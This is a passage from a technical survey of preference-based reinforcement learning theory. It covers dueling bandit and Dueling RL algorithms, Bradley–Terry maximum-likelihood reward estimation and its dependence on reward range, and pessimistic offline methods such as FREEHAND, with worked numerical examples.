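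The regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the flatness of the sigmoid, and doesn't depend on K. A more complicated algorithm reduces this to √(dT log K), again up to logarithmic factors in T. Saha also proved that no algorithm can do better than √(dT), even if the user picks a favourite from a larger set instead of a pair. The simpler algorithm often did better in experiments. Its bound is also competitive when there are very many options. If K is 2^d, for example, log K is proportional to d and both bounds are of order d√T.

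Later work relaxed the assumption that rewards are linear. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, assume only that a given class of functions contains the true win probabilities. Ben Yahmed and colleagues allow general reward functions and use no shortlist. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the options x and x′ that maximise

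f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′),

where f̂ is the best-fitting reward function. The term ω is the largest disagreement about the gap between x and x′ among the reward functions that fit the data nearly as well. Since ω is zero for an option paired with itself, the agent tends to compare different options while it is still uncertain.

### Dueling RL: treating policies as points in feature space

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) extended the shortlist method to trajectories in *Dueling RL*. They assume that a known function φ maps each trajectory τ to d numerical features, and that the trajectory's return is r\*(τ) = φ(τ)·w\*, where the weights w\* are unknown. For a delivery robot, the features might include the distance travelled and whether the parcel arrived intact. The features need not be sums over steps, so the best policy may not be Markov.

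Let φ(π) be the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories policy π produces. The policy's expected return is then J(π) = φ(π)·w\*. Each of the 10³⁰ policies becomes a point in d-dimensional space, so the agent needs to learn only d weights to rank them all. It learns these weights from the trajectories the judge saw, so it can discover that policy B in the earlier example is better than A even though B loses most duels.

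If the agent knows the environment's dynamics, it can calculate φ(π) for any policy. In each round, it then does the following:

1. It fits weights w to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large weights.
2. It keeps every policy π that could still be optimal, meaning that (φ(π) − φ(π′))·w + γ·u(π, π′) ≥ 0 for every rival π′. Here u is the same uncertainty measure as before, applied to the policies' average features, and γ sets how much estimation error to allow for.
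3. It picks the two remaining policies with the highest u.
4. It runs each policy once and records which trajectory the judge prefers.

The regret stays low because duels with high regret are also informative. With high probability, the optimal policy π\* is always among the remaining policies. Any other remaining policy π has an estimated shortfall of at most γ·u(π\*, π), and the estimate is wrong by at most the same amount, so the true shortfall is at most 2γ·u(π\*, π). The agent chose the pair with the highest uncertainty, so the shortfall is also at most 2γ times that pair's uncertainty. A duel can therefore have high regret only if its uncertainty is high, and each such duel reduces the uncertainty for similar pairs. Because there are only d independent directions to learn about, the uncertainties add up to about √(dT) over T rounds. Since γ is proportional to √d, the total regret is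 about d√T.

In full, the leading terms of the regret bound are

(κ + BW) · d · √T,

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features and T is the number of duels. B is the largest possible length of a feature vector and W the largest possible length of the weight vector, so no return can exceed BW in size. The factor κ, the largest inverse slope of the sigmoid, can grow exponentially with the range of returns. The horizon doesn't appear, but if the features are sums over steps, B may grow in proportion to H. As an illustration, if κ = 5, BW = 1 and d = 10, the average regret per duel falls to 0.1 after about 360,000 duels.

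If the dynamics are unknown, the agent estimates them from how often it has seen each transition. It then gives policies a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, both when it decides which policies to keep and when it picks a pair. For S states and A actions, the regret bound becomes

κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^1.5 · S√(AdT),

again up to constant and logarithmic factors, with B and W fixed. The two new terms are the cost of learning the dynamics. With 100 states, four actions, a horizon of 20, ten features and κ = 5, they are together more than a thousand times as large as the first term. A wide range of returns could reverse this by making κ enormous.

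These bounds limit the number of duels but don't cover computing time. Steps 2 and 3 search over all policies, including those that depend on the whole history, and such a search is practical only in very small problems.

### Dueling posterior sampling and the first finite-time guarantees

An earlier algorithm avoids this search. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible dynamics and another over the reward for each action in each state. In each round, it draws two independent samples from these distributions, calculates the best policy for each and runs both, then updates the distributions using the judge's answer. At first, the samples differ widely and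 the agent tries different behaviour. As it learns, both policies approach the optimal one. Finding the best policy for a sample is a standard planning problem, so each round takes much less computation than in Dueling RL.

To assign credit, the agent describes each trajectory by how often it took each action in each state. If the only difference between two trajectories is that one crossed a patch of mud twice, the judge's answer is evidence about the reward for crossing mud. Most pairs have many differences, so the agent uses Bayesian linear regression to separate their contributions over many comparisons.

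The guarantee depends on stronger assumptions than those of Pacchiano and colleagues. The return must be a sum of rewards for individual steps, and the link function must be linear, so that the win probability is 1/2 plus a constant times the gap in return. This can only hold for small gaps, since a probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee is also asymptotic and averages over the agent's initial beliefs, so it doesn't bound the regret after a given number of duels.

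*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first such guarantees, bounding the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy. Its algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. In each state, a dueling bandit algorithm compares actions by following each one with the policy already learned for the later steps. However, Pacchiano and colleagues note that the guarantee requires the win probabilities to satisfy two conditions. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of the two margins. Under the stochastic triangle inequality, the margin of A over C is at most the sum of the other two. Xu and colleagues also didn't show that their sample complexity was the best possible.

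Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, replaced linear returns with general function classes for both preferences and dynamics. Their algorithm's regret still grows like √T, multiplied by a polynomial in the horizon and in the complexity of these classes. They measure complexity partly by the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of queries in which the earlier answers never determine the next one. For returns that are linear in d features, it is about d, because d well-chosen answers determine all the weights. For some other classes, it grows exponentially with d.

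### Turning a preference problem into a reward problem

Each of these algorithms needed its own analysis. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) argue that a separate analysis is often unnecessary, because an agent can convert comparisons into approximate rewards and give them to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm.

The conversion starts with a fixed baseline trajectory τ₀. Only differences in return matter, so the agent only needs to estimate the gap r\*(τ) − r\*(τ₀). It asks the judge to compare τ with τ₀ many times, then applies the inverse link function to the win rate. For example, if τ wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap under the Bradley–Terry model is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, with a standard error of about 0.23.

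Doing this for every trajectory would take far too many comparisons, so the agent keeps a confidence set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. It asks the judge only if these functions differ noticeably on the new gap. If they give roughly the same value, it uses that value instead. The eluder dimension limits how often the functions can differ noticeably, so the number of comparisons needn't grow with the number of episodes.

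The argument has several conditions:

- The class of reward functions must contain the true one and have a small eluder dimension.
- The agent must know the link function, and its slope must stay above some positive minimum.
- The judge must be able to compare trajectories with the baseline repeatedly and give independent answers.
- The reinforcement learning algorithm must tolerate small errors in its rewards.

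Under these conditions, preferences are not fundamentally harder to learn from than rewards, although the agent may need many more answers if the link function is flat. When no reward function explains the preferences, Wang and colleagues reduce the problem to finding an equilibrium of a game.

The last condition can fail if the agent knows only the total return but the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for each step. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two steps, in which only the action in the second step matters:

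| Reward function | Step 1 | Step 2, action a | Step 2, action b | Total with a | Total with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the agent has only ever taken action b, both reward functions predict the observed total of 0.39 exactly, even though the false one is wrong by 0.20 at each step. If the agent adopts the false one, it ranks b as best, keeps choosing b, and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Chen and colleagues show that even a standard algorithm designed to explore can get stuck this way forever if it treats the fitted rewards as correct.

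### When one outcome per episode is enough

Their solution is to choose the reward function together with a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each state and action. The agent acts on the combination with the highest predicted return among those that fit the data. In the example, the predicted return is 0.40 under the true reward function and 0.39 under the false one, so the agent tries action a and discovers that it is better.

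Chen and colleagues first develop this method for an agent that observes the total reward at the end of each episode, then adapt it to comparisons. Because comparisons reveal only differences in return, the adapted agent maximises the predicted return relative to a fixed reference policy, minus two penalties. One penalty is for fitting the judge's answers poorly, and the other is for inconsistency between the value function and the rewards.

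For each h from 1 to H, the agent collects data by following its new policy for the first h steps and the reference policy for the rest of the episode. The judge then compares the resulting trajectory with one from the reference policy alone. Since only the switching point varies, the results help show how much each step contributes.

The number of episodes needed to come within ε of the optimal return is of order

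C_cov · H³ / ε²,

multiplied by a measure of how rich the function classes are and by logarithmic factors. For comparisons, there is an additional factor that grows exponentially with the steepness parameter of the Bradley–Terry model. The coverability coefficient C_cov is

C_cov = min_μ max_{π,h,s,a} d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a),

where d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. The coefficient measures how well a single distribution μ can cover the behaviour of all the policies under consideration. With S states and A actions, it is at most SA, because a uniform μ achieves this ratio. In a contextual bandit, it is at most A however many contexts there are, since the agent's policy can't influence which context appears.

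The guarantee assumes that the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the function classes contain, at least approximately, the true rewards and the optimal value function. It also requires completeness, which means that a class of helper functions must contain the prediction formed by adding any candidate reward for the current step to any candidate value function for the next step. Under these conditions, learning from only the total reward takes at most about H times as many episodes as a standard algorithm needs when given every reward. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies the corresponding increase in the amount of data needed when learning from recorded data.

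If the environment is deterministic and the agent observes total rewards, a simpler algorithm works without the completeness assumption. The reward for a step is then exactly the difference between the optimal value before and after it, so the agent doesn't need a separate reward function. The proven bound on the number of episodes grows with H⁴ instead of H³.

### When the agent needs a reward for every step

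Without low coverability, learning from totals can be exponentially harder. Chen and colleagues prove this with another two-step problem, in which the agent even knows the dynamics. The environment hides one direction v among a huge number of possible directions in d-dimensional space. The agent's first action is to choose a direction a, and the two rewards are

- step 1: (1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − b)) / 3
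- step 2: (1 − a·v) / 3

The threshold b makes the max term zero unless a is exactly v. An agent that sees both rewards can use the second to tell how close its guess a is to v, since a·v measures their similarity. About d²/ε² episodes are then enough to find a nearly optimal policy.

The two a·v terms cancel in the total, which averages 2/3 for every wrong guess, however close, and about 0.78 for the right one. An agent that sees only the total can therefore do little better than try the directions one by one. The number of directions grows exponentially with d, and for d = 100 the construction allows about 640 million. Comparisons don't help either, because when two wrong guesses are compared, each is preferred with probability 50%.

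This is consistent with the C_cov · H³/ε² guarantee, because C_cov is exponentially large here. Each direction leads to its own state, so no single distribution can cover them all well. An agent that sees every reward can overcome this by exploiting the simple form of the second reward, but adding the two rewards hides that structure. Dueling RL avoids the problem by assuming that the total return is linear in known features, which is not true in this example.

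## Estimating a reward function from recorded comparisons

An offline learner's first task is to find a reward function that explains its n recorded comparisons. The standard method is maximum likelihood.

### Maximum likelihood as logistic regression

Each record i contains two trajectories, A_i and B_i, and a label y_i, which is 1 if the judge preferred B_i and 0 if the judge preferred A_i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a candidate reward function r implies that B_i wins with probability p_i = σ(r(B_i) − r(A_i)). The log-likelihood of r is

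L(r) = Σ_i [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)],

which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that r gave to the judge's actual answers. The learner chooses the r with the highest L. Suppose there are three records, and one candidate gave the actual answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its log-likelihood is −1.02. A candidate that gave them 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 scores −4.63, because one confident mistake outweighs two confident successes.

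If the return is a weighted sum of known features, r(τ) = θ·φ(τ), then p_i depends only on the feature difference x_i = φ(B_i) − φ(A_i), and p_i = σ(θ·x_i). This is ordinary logistic regression with x_i as the input and no intercept. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

Σ_i (y_i − p_i) x_i.

Each record shifts the weights along its feature difference x_i, in proportion to the error in the current prediction. If B_i won and the model gave it a 60% chance, the record contributes 0.4x_i to the gradient; at 99%, it contributes only 0.01x_i. With linear rewards, every local maximum of L is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent approaches the highest value. Christiano et al. and Ouyang et al. train neural networks with the same kind of objective, but with these networks the search may stop short of the best fit.

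The method works because the true reward function has the highest expected log-likelihood. Zhu and colleagues show that any other function's expected log-likelihood falls short by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities, summed over the pairs. The divergence is zero only when the probabilities agree. This also holds for nonlinear rewards.

A finite dataset may have no best fit. If the judge preferred the undamaged parcel in every record, L keeps rising as the weight on "undamaged" grows, so no finite weight maximises it. Zhu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the weight vector has length at most B.

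### What the estimate gets right

For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_D ≤ C · κ · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where θ̂ is the estimate, θ\* the true weights, d the number of features, C a fixed constant and κ the largest inverse slope of the sigmoid. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the square root is 0.036.

The subscript D marks a norm that depends on the data:

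‖v‖_D = √((1/n) Σ_i (v·x_i)²).

If v is the error in the weights, v·x_i is the resulting error in the predicted reward gap of pair i. The norm is therefore the root-mean-square error in these gaps over the recorded pairs. It can be small even if some weights are badly wrong.

Suppose a delivery robot's return depends on the distance it travels and on whether the parcel arrives intact. In 9,900 of 10,000 recorded pairs, the trajectories differ by one kilometre and agree about the parcel. In the other 100, they differ only in whether the parcel is intact. If the weight errors are e₁ for distance and e₂ for the parcel, then

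‖e‖_D = √(0.99e₁² + 0.01e₂²).

If this norm is at most 0.05, the distance weight is wrong by at most 0.05, but the parcel weight could be wrong by as much as 0.5. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the plausible weights form an ellipse about ten times as long as it is wide. Without the 100 parcel comparisons, the ellipse would become an infinitely long strip, and the parcel weight could be anything.

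The data can also leave a combination of weights undetermined. Suppose that in every recorded pair, the robot that travelled one kilometre further also damaged its parcel. The data then determine only the sum of the two penalties. A penalty of 1 for the distance and 3 for the damage fits as well as 3 for the distance and 1 for the damage. These two options give different penalties to a robot that travels the extra kilometre without damaging its parcel, and more records of the same kind won't show which is correct.

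For a new pair with feature difference z, the error in the predicted gap is at most

C · κ · √(d + ln(1/δ)) · u(z),

where u(z) = √(zᵀV⁻¹z) is the uncertainty measure from the online algorithms of Saha and of Pacchiano and colleagues, with V now summed over the recorded pairs. In the first robot example, u is 0.01 for one kilometre of distance and 0.1 for the parcel.

If some direction has no data, V has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues then add a small multiple of the identity matrix to V/n. With their suggested multiple, the bound in such a direction is of the same order as B, so the data add little to what was assumed at the start. A policy that relies on these directions can fail no matter how large n is, which is why the offline algorithms add pessimism.

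The proof compares the log-likelihood's gradient with its curvature. At the true weights, the gradient is pure noise because y_i equals p_i on average. Suitably scaled, the gradient averaged over the records has size about √(d/n). The curvature determines how far this noise can move the peak of the log-likelihood. At record i, the curvature is the slope of the sigmoid, p_i(1 − p_i), which is at least 1/κ, so the peak can move by at most about κ√(d/n).

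If each return is at most R in absolute value, two returns can differ by up to 2R, and κ must account for gaps that large. Zhu and colleagues state their lemma for single choices with R instead of 2R, but their proof uses 2R. For trajectories, R can grow in proportion to the horizon H, so κ can grow exponentially with H.

### General reward functions

Zhan and colleagues replace linear rewards with any class of functions, such as those a given neural network can represent. They assume realizability, meaning that the class contains the true reward function. They also need a way to measure the size of an infinite class, since a large class is likely to contain a wrong function that fits the data by chance.

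The bracketing number measures the size of the class of reward functions. A bracket sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each answer, for every pair of trajectories. In an ε-bracket, the gaps between the limits for the two answers add up to at most ε. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets such that every reward function in the class has its predictions inside one of them. Functions in the same bracket make nearly the same predictions, so the proof can treat them as one.

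For example, suppose that returns depend on one feature, which differs by at most 1 between any two trajectories, and that its weight lies between 0 and 1. For a pair that differs by exactly 1, the predicted probability lies between 50% and 73%. With ε = 0.02, each bracket spans one percentage point, so 24 brackets are enough. Halving ε roughly doubles this number. With d weights, the bracket counts for the individual weights multiply together, but the guarantees depend only on the logarithm of the total, which grows like d ln(1/ε).

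Zhan and colleagues' argument then goes from likelihoods to probabilities, and from probabilities to rewards:

1. **The true function fits nearly as well as the best one.** For any fixed candidate, the ratio of its likelihood to the true function's likelihood averages 1 over the judge's random answers. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that any of them beats the true function by a factor of more than 1,000/δ is therefore at most δ. For δ = 0.05, this means that the true function's log-likelihood is within 9.9 of the highest, however many comparisons there are. For infinite classes, N(1/n) takes the place of the 1,000. The functions within this distance of the best fit form the confidence set.
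2. **Every function in the confidence set predicts the answers well.** Averaged over pairs drawn in the same way as the data, the squared error in the predicted probability is at most about ln(N(1/n)/δ)/n.
3. **Good probabilities imply good reward gaps.** If two reward gaps differ by 1, their probabilities differ by at least 1/κ. An error in probability can therefore become at most κ times as large when converted into an error in the gap. The average squared error in the gaps is at most about κ² ln(N(1/n)/δ)/n.

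The result has the same form as the linear one, with ln N in place of d, and it again covers only pairs like the recorded ones. It also assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting function. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the parameters, but their bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as n grows. Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the errors in reward gaps instead.

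### Why near-certain answers are expensive

The factor κ enters in the third step. The sigmoid's slope at a gap of x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and the reciprocal of that slope is eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ. The slope is smallest at the largest possible gap, so κ, the reciprocal at that gap, is about 150 if returns range over 5 units and about 22,000 if they range over 10. If a learner's predicted probabilities are wrong by one percentage point, the reward gaps could be wrong by 1.5 when κ = 150. When κ = 22,000, the bound on the error is 220, although no error can exceed 20 because all gaps lie between −10 and 10.

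The sample size in the guarantee contains a factor of κ², so each additional unit of range multiplies the sample size by about 7.4, and increasing the range from 5 to 10 multiplies it by about 21,000.

Some of this cost is real. Suppose a learner could compare the same two trajectories repeatedly and wanted to estimate the reward gap with a standard error of 0.1:

| True gap | Win rate of the better trajectory | Comparisons needed |
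|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

When one trajectory nearly always wins, almost all the information about the size of the gap comes from the rare upsets. Gaps of 5 and 10 both require enough comparisons to include about 100 upsets, but upsets are 150 times rarer at a gap of 10, so it requires about 150 times as many comparisons. If the true gap is 5, there is an even chance that 100 comparisons contain no upset, in which case the records can't be used to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 50.

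The numbers in the table grow like κ, whereas the guarantees contain κ². The extra factor in Zhu and colleagues' linear bound comes from the proof, which assumes the lowest possible curvature for every record but as much noise as if every comparison were close. But a near-certain answer has little noise as well as little curvature. For large samples, the standard theory of logistic regression accounts for both and gives an error of at most about √(κd/n), so the required sample size grows like κ. This bound still assumes that all the pairs are as lopsided as possible, and the estimate can be much more precise if most of the recorded pairs are close.

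Trajectories with intermediate returns also reduce the number of comparisons needed. If a dataset contains trajectories with returns of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the learner can estimate the gap of 10 by adding its estimates of the five gaps of 2. It then needs about 24,000 comparisons in total, instead of 2.2 million, to reach the same standard error of 0.1.

### Reducing the dependence on the reward range

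An agent that chooses its own comparisons can create such intermediate steps. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to fine-tune language models. Many earlier methods compare the current model's replies with those of the initial model. As the current model improves, its replies are preferred almost every time, even when they are far from the best possible, so the comparisons no longer show how to improve it further.

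The SE-POPO algorithm divides training into intervals. In each one, it trains a policy to beat a fixed opponent as often as possible, and that policy becomes the next opponent. Even against a weak opponent, a high win rate guarantees that the reward improves by some constant amount, so about R intervals are enough if rewards range over R units. Once the opponent is good enough that a reply's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, the reply's reward falls short of the best possible by at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. The factor for converting win rate to reward therefore grows linearly with R instead of exponentially.

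Coming within ε of the best policy takes on the order of dR⁷/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues describe this as the first such bound for online fine-tuning that is polynomial in R. The improvement appears only at larger values of R. At R = 5, R⁷ is 78,000 and κ² is 23,000, but at R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and κ² is 485 million. The main proof assumes that the win probabilities are linear in known features, although an extension covers more general classes.

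They also tested the choice of opponent by training an 8-billion-parameter language model over several rounds, with a reward model as the judge. Rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds when one reply in each pair came from the initial model, but changed much more when both came from the current model. The win rates against the initial model were similar, at 89% and 91%, so they showed little of this difference.

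Ben Yahmed and colleagues get a regret bound of order d√T + κd³ for online bandits with linear rewards, where T is the number of rounds. As their agent learns, it increasingly compares good options with each other. The sigmoid is steepest for such pairs, with a slope close to 1/4, so κ doesn't multiply the √T term. However, with ten features and κ = 22,000, the κd³ term is larger for about the first five trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm did much better than the bound suggests in simulations with 30 options, where it had lower regret than most of its competitors within 2,000 rounds.

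Another way to avoid a large κ is to assume a narrow range of rewards. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), which also studies online learning, assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so κ is only about 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, no reply can then beat another more than 73% of the time, so the assumption doesn't fit questions with one correct answer.

An offline learner can't choose more evenly matched options once the data is recorded, but the designer can change what the judge compares. Zhan and colleagues analyse data in which the judge compares two actions in the same state, according to the return each would lead to if the agent acted optimally afterwards. κ then depends on the largest loss from a single action rather than on the range of whole returns. If returns range from 0 to 20 but one wrong action lowers the return by at most 2, κ falls from about 485 million to 9.5. However,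 the judge has to foresee how the episode would continue, and the guarantee requires that the best action is usually better than the others by a clear margin.

### Rankings of more than two options

A judge may also rank K options at once. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, in which the judge picks each option as the best with probability proportional to exp(reward), then picks the next best from the remaining options in the same way, until all are ranked. If three replies have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first is picked as the best with probability 0.67 and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so the judge ranks all three correctly with probability 0.49. For K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

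The learner can maximise the likelihood of the whole ranking of K items, or split it into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. The pairs are not independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, and the third comparison adds no information. Zhu and colleagues show that both estimates still converge to the true weights under the Plackett–Luce model, because each pair on its own follows the Bradley–Terry model.

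For large samples, the full likelihood is more efficient than splitting. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, it had a smaller error, and its advantage was greater with nine options than with four. Its finite-sample bound is worse, however, because it contains an additional factor of K², or 81 for nine options. Zhu and colleagues think this factor probably comes from a loose proof. They consider only small K because people find it hard to compare many options at once, and they cite a recommendation of no more than seven, though InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine.

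## Pessimism, or choosing a policy by its worst plausible reward

A reward function can fit the recorded comparisons well and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose an offline learner must choose one of three options, X, Y and Z. The true reward of X is 1 higher than that of Y, and the true reward of Z is 1 lower than that of Y. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of X with Y, of which X won 731, and a single comparison of Z with Y.

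Under the Bradley–Terry model, Z has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives Z the largest lead over Y that the class of reward functions allows, because the data contain no comparison that Z lost. If the class limits each lead over Y to between −3 and 3, the estimate puts Z at 3 and X at 1. A learner that maximizes the estimated reward then chooses Z, whose true reward is 2 lower than X's. If Z loses the comparison, the learner chooses X and loses nothing. The expected loss is 0.27 × 2, or about 0.54. Another million comparisons of X with Y would not reduce this loss, because they contain no information about Z.

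A pessimistic learner judges each option by the worst reward that still fits the data. Suppose it keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within 2 of the highest. If Z won its comparison, the leads over Y are:

| Option | True lead | Best-fitting lead | Worst plausible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −1 | 3 | −1.9 |

A lead of −1.9 would give Z only a 13% chance of winning, but one surprising answer isn't enough to rule out that lead. For X, 1,000 answers rule out any lead below 0.86. The pessimistic learner therefore chooses X. It also chooses X if Z lost, so its loss is zero either way. The exact slack matters little here. With a slack of 9.9, the value derived earlier for a class of 1,000 candidates, the worst plausible leads are 0.69 for X and −3 for Z, so the learner still chooses X.

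*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of offline learning from numeric rewards, gives the general argument. If every option's plausible range contains its true value, the chosen option's true value is at least its worst plausible value. That worst plausible value is at least as high as X's, because otherwise the learner would have chosen X. The loss is therefore at most the gap between X's true value and its worst plausible value, here 1 − 0.86 = 0.14. This bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty about Z. A learner that chooses by its best estimates has no such guarantee, since an error on any option can mislead it.

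The online algorithms described earlier do the opposite and treat uncertain options as if they were good. That works when the agent can try an option and discover its mistake, which an offline learner can't do. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes offline coverage as inherited, meaning that the learner can't improve it and has to guard against its gaps.

### Greedy maximum likelihood can fail at every sample size

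Zhu and colleagues turned this kind of failure into a theorem. They constructed a problem with four actions in which the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward, has an expected loss of at least 0.1 however many comparisons the learner has. The true weights of the two features that matter are −1 and 0.1:

| Action | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
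| a₁ | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The best action is a₄. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in feature 2, so the learner can estimate the weight of feature 2 very accurately. The remaining comparison is between a₂ and a₃, which differ only in feature 1. If a₂ wins, which happens with probability 0.27, the estimated weight of feature 1 is positive, although the true weight is −1. The learner then prefers a₁ to a₄ and a₂ to a₃, so it chooses a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 in reward compared with a₄.

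The bound of 0.1 is conservative, since the expected loss approaches 0.27 as n grows. The proof covers n above 500. Zhu and colleagues also simulated the problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, running 100 trials at each size. The error of the estimated weights, measured on the recorded pairs, shrank as expected. The greedy policy's loss stayed high, while the loss of a pessimistic policy based on the same estimate fell towards zero.

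This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantee for maximum likelihood, which bounds only the average error over the recorded pairs. Only one of the n pairs involves feature 1, so the error in that feature's weight, which misleads the greedy policy, barely affects the average.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood for linear rewards

To correct this, Zhu and colleagues take the ellipse of plausible weights around the estimate θ̂ and judge each policy by the least favourable weights inside it. Because the reward is linear, this minimum has a simple formula. If φ(π) is the average feature vector of policy π, its pessimistic value is

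θ̂ · (φ(π) − v) − C · κ · √(d + ln(1/δ)) · u(φ(π) − v).

The first term is the ordinary estimate, measured relative to a reference vector v. The second, a penalty for uncertainty, contains κ, the largest inverse slope of the sigmoid, and u, the uncertainty measure from the previous section. In the delivery robot example, a policy that changes whether the parcel arrives intact gets ten times the penalty of one that changes the distance by one kilometre.

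In the four-action problem with v = 0, u is 1/√(n − 1) for a₄ but stays near 1 for a₁ and a₂ however large n becomes. The penalty on a₄ therefore vanishes as data accumulate, while the penalty on a₁ and a₂ stays large enough to outweigh their estimated advantage. Action a₃ has no features and so no penalty. The learner may choose a₃ while a₄'s small lead is still uncertain, but this loses only 0.1.

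In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the pessimistic policy against the optimal policy π\* is at most

C · κ · √(d + ln(1/δ)) · u(φ(π\*) − v),

with a different constant C. If the data cover the optimal policy, u shrinks like 1/√n, and the loss follows the best possible rate, √(d/n). The bound also holds with any other policy in place of π\*, which is useful when the data don't cover the optimal one.

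If the learner knows the dynamics, the same method works for whole trajectories, with features summed over the steps. The simple formula does not apply to neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty used in training InstructGPT serves a similar purpose by keeping the policy near behaviour that the data cover.

### FREEHAND, line by line

Zhan and colleagues extended pessimism to general reward functions with an algorithm called FREEHAND, short for offline reinforcement learning with human feedback. Its inputs are the n records, a slack ζ, a reference distribution μ_ref over trajectories and, in the basic version, the environment's true dynamics. It has three steps:

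1. Find the reward function r̂ with the highest log-likelihood L(r̂).
2. Form the confidence set R, which contains every reward function r in the class with L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ.
3. Return the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all r in R, of J(π; r) − E_ref[r].

Here J(π; r) is the expected return of π if r is the true reward function, and E_ref[r] is the average return of the reference trajectories under the same r. In step 3, the learner finds, for each policy, the plausible reward function under which that policy compares worst with the reference. It then returns the policy whose worst comparison is best. The worst-case reward function can differ between policies, so the learner cannot compute a single pessimistic reward function and then optimise a policy for it. The search covers all policies, including those that depend on the whole history.

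To keep the true reward function in R, Zhan and colleagues set the slack to a constant times ln(N(1/n)/δ), where N is the bracketing number from the previous section.

A more direct method would be to estimate each policy's return and subtract an error bound. Jiang and Xie explain why this is difficult when there are many steps. The error bound depends on how well the data cover the policy, which in turn depends on which states the policy visits, and a learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't calculate this. Taking the minimum over a set avoids the problem. If the data hardly cover a policy, the set contains reward functions that assign it different returns, so the minimum is low, and the learner doesn't have to measure coverage explicitly. In offline learning from numeric rewards, the corresponding set contains value functions consistent with the data.

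Step 3 is computationally hard in general, so practical versions replace the set with a penalty for poor fit.

### Why pessimism needs a reference

Comparisons reveal only differences in return, so each reward function in R has an arbitrary overall level. Without a reference, that level can determine which function looks least favourable. Suppose R contains just two functions, the data compare only X with Y, and the first function is the true one:

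| Reward function | X | Y | Z | Lead of X over Y | Lead of Z over Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| False | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both functions fit the data equally well. The false one has lower values throughout, so it gives the minimum for every option: 1 for X and 1.5 for Z. The learner would choose Z and lose 2. It would ignore the possibility that Z is worse than Y, because the function in which Z is worse has higher values throughout. Measured relative to Y, the worst values are 1 for X and −1 for Z, so the learner chooses X.

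The reference also provides a safety guarantee. Suppose μ_ref is the distribution of trajectories from some policy π_ref, such as the policy that generated one trajectory in each recorded pair. The lead of π_ref over the reference is zero under every reward function, so its worst plausible lead is zero. FREEHAND returns the policy with the highest worst plausible lead, so the learned policy's worst plausible lead is at least zero. If the true reward function is in R, the learned policy is therefore at least as good as π_ref, however small the dataset is and however poorly it covers other policies. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the data distribution as the reference for this reason.

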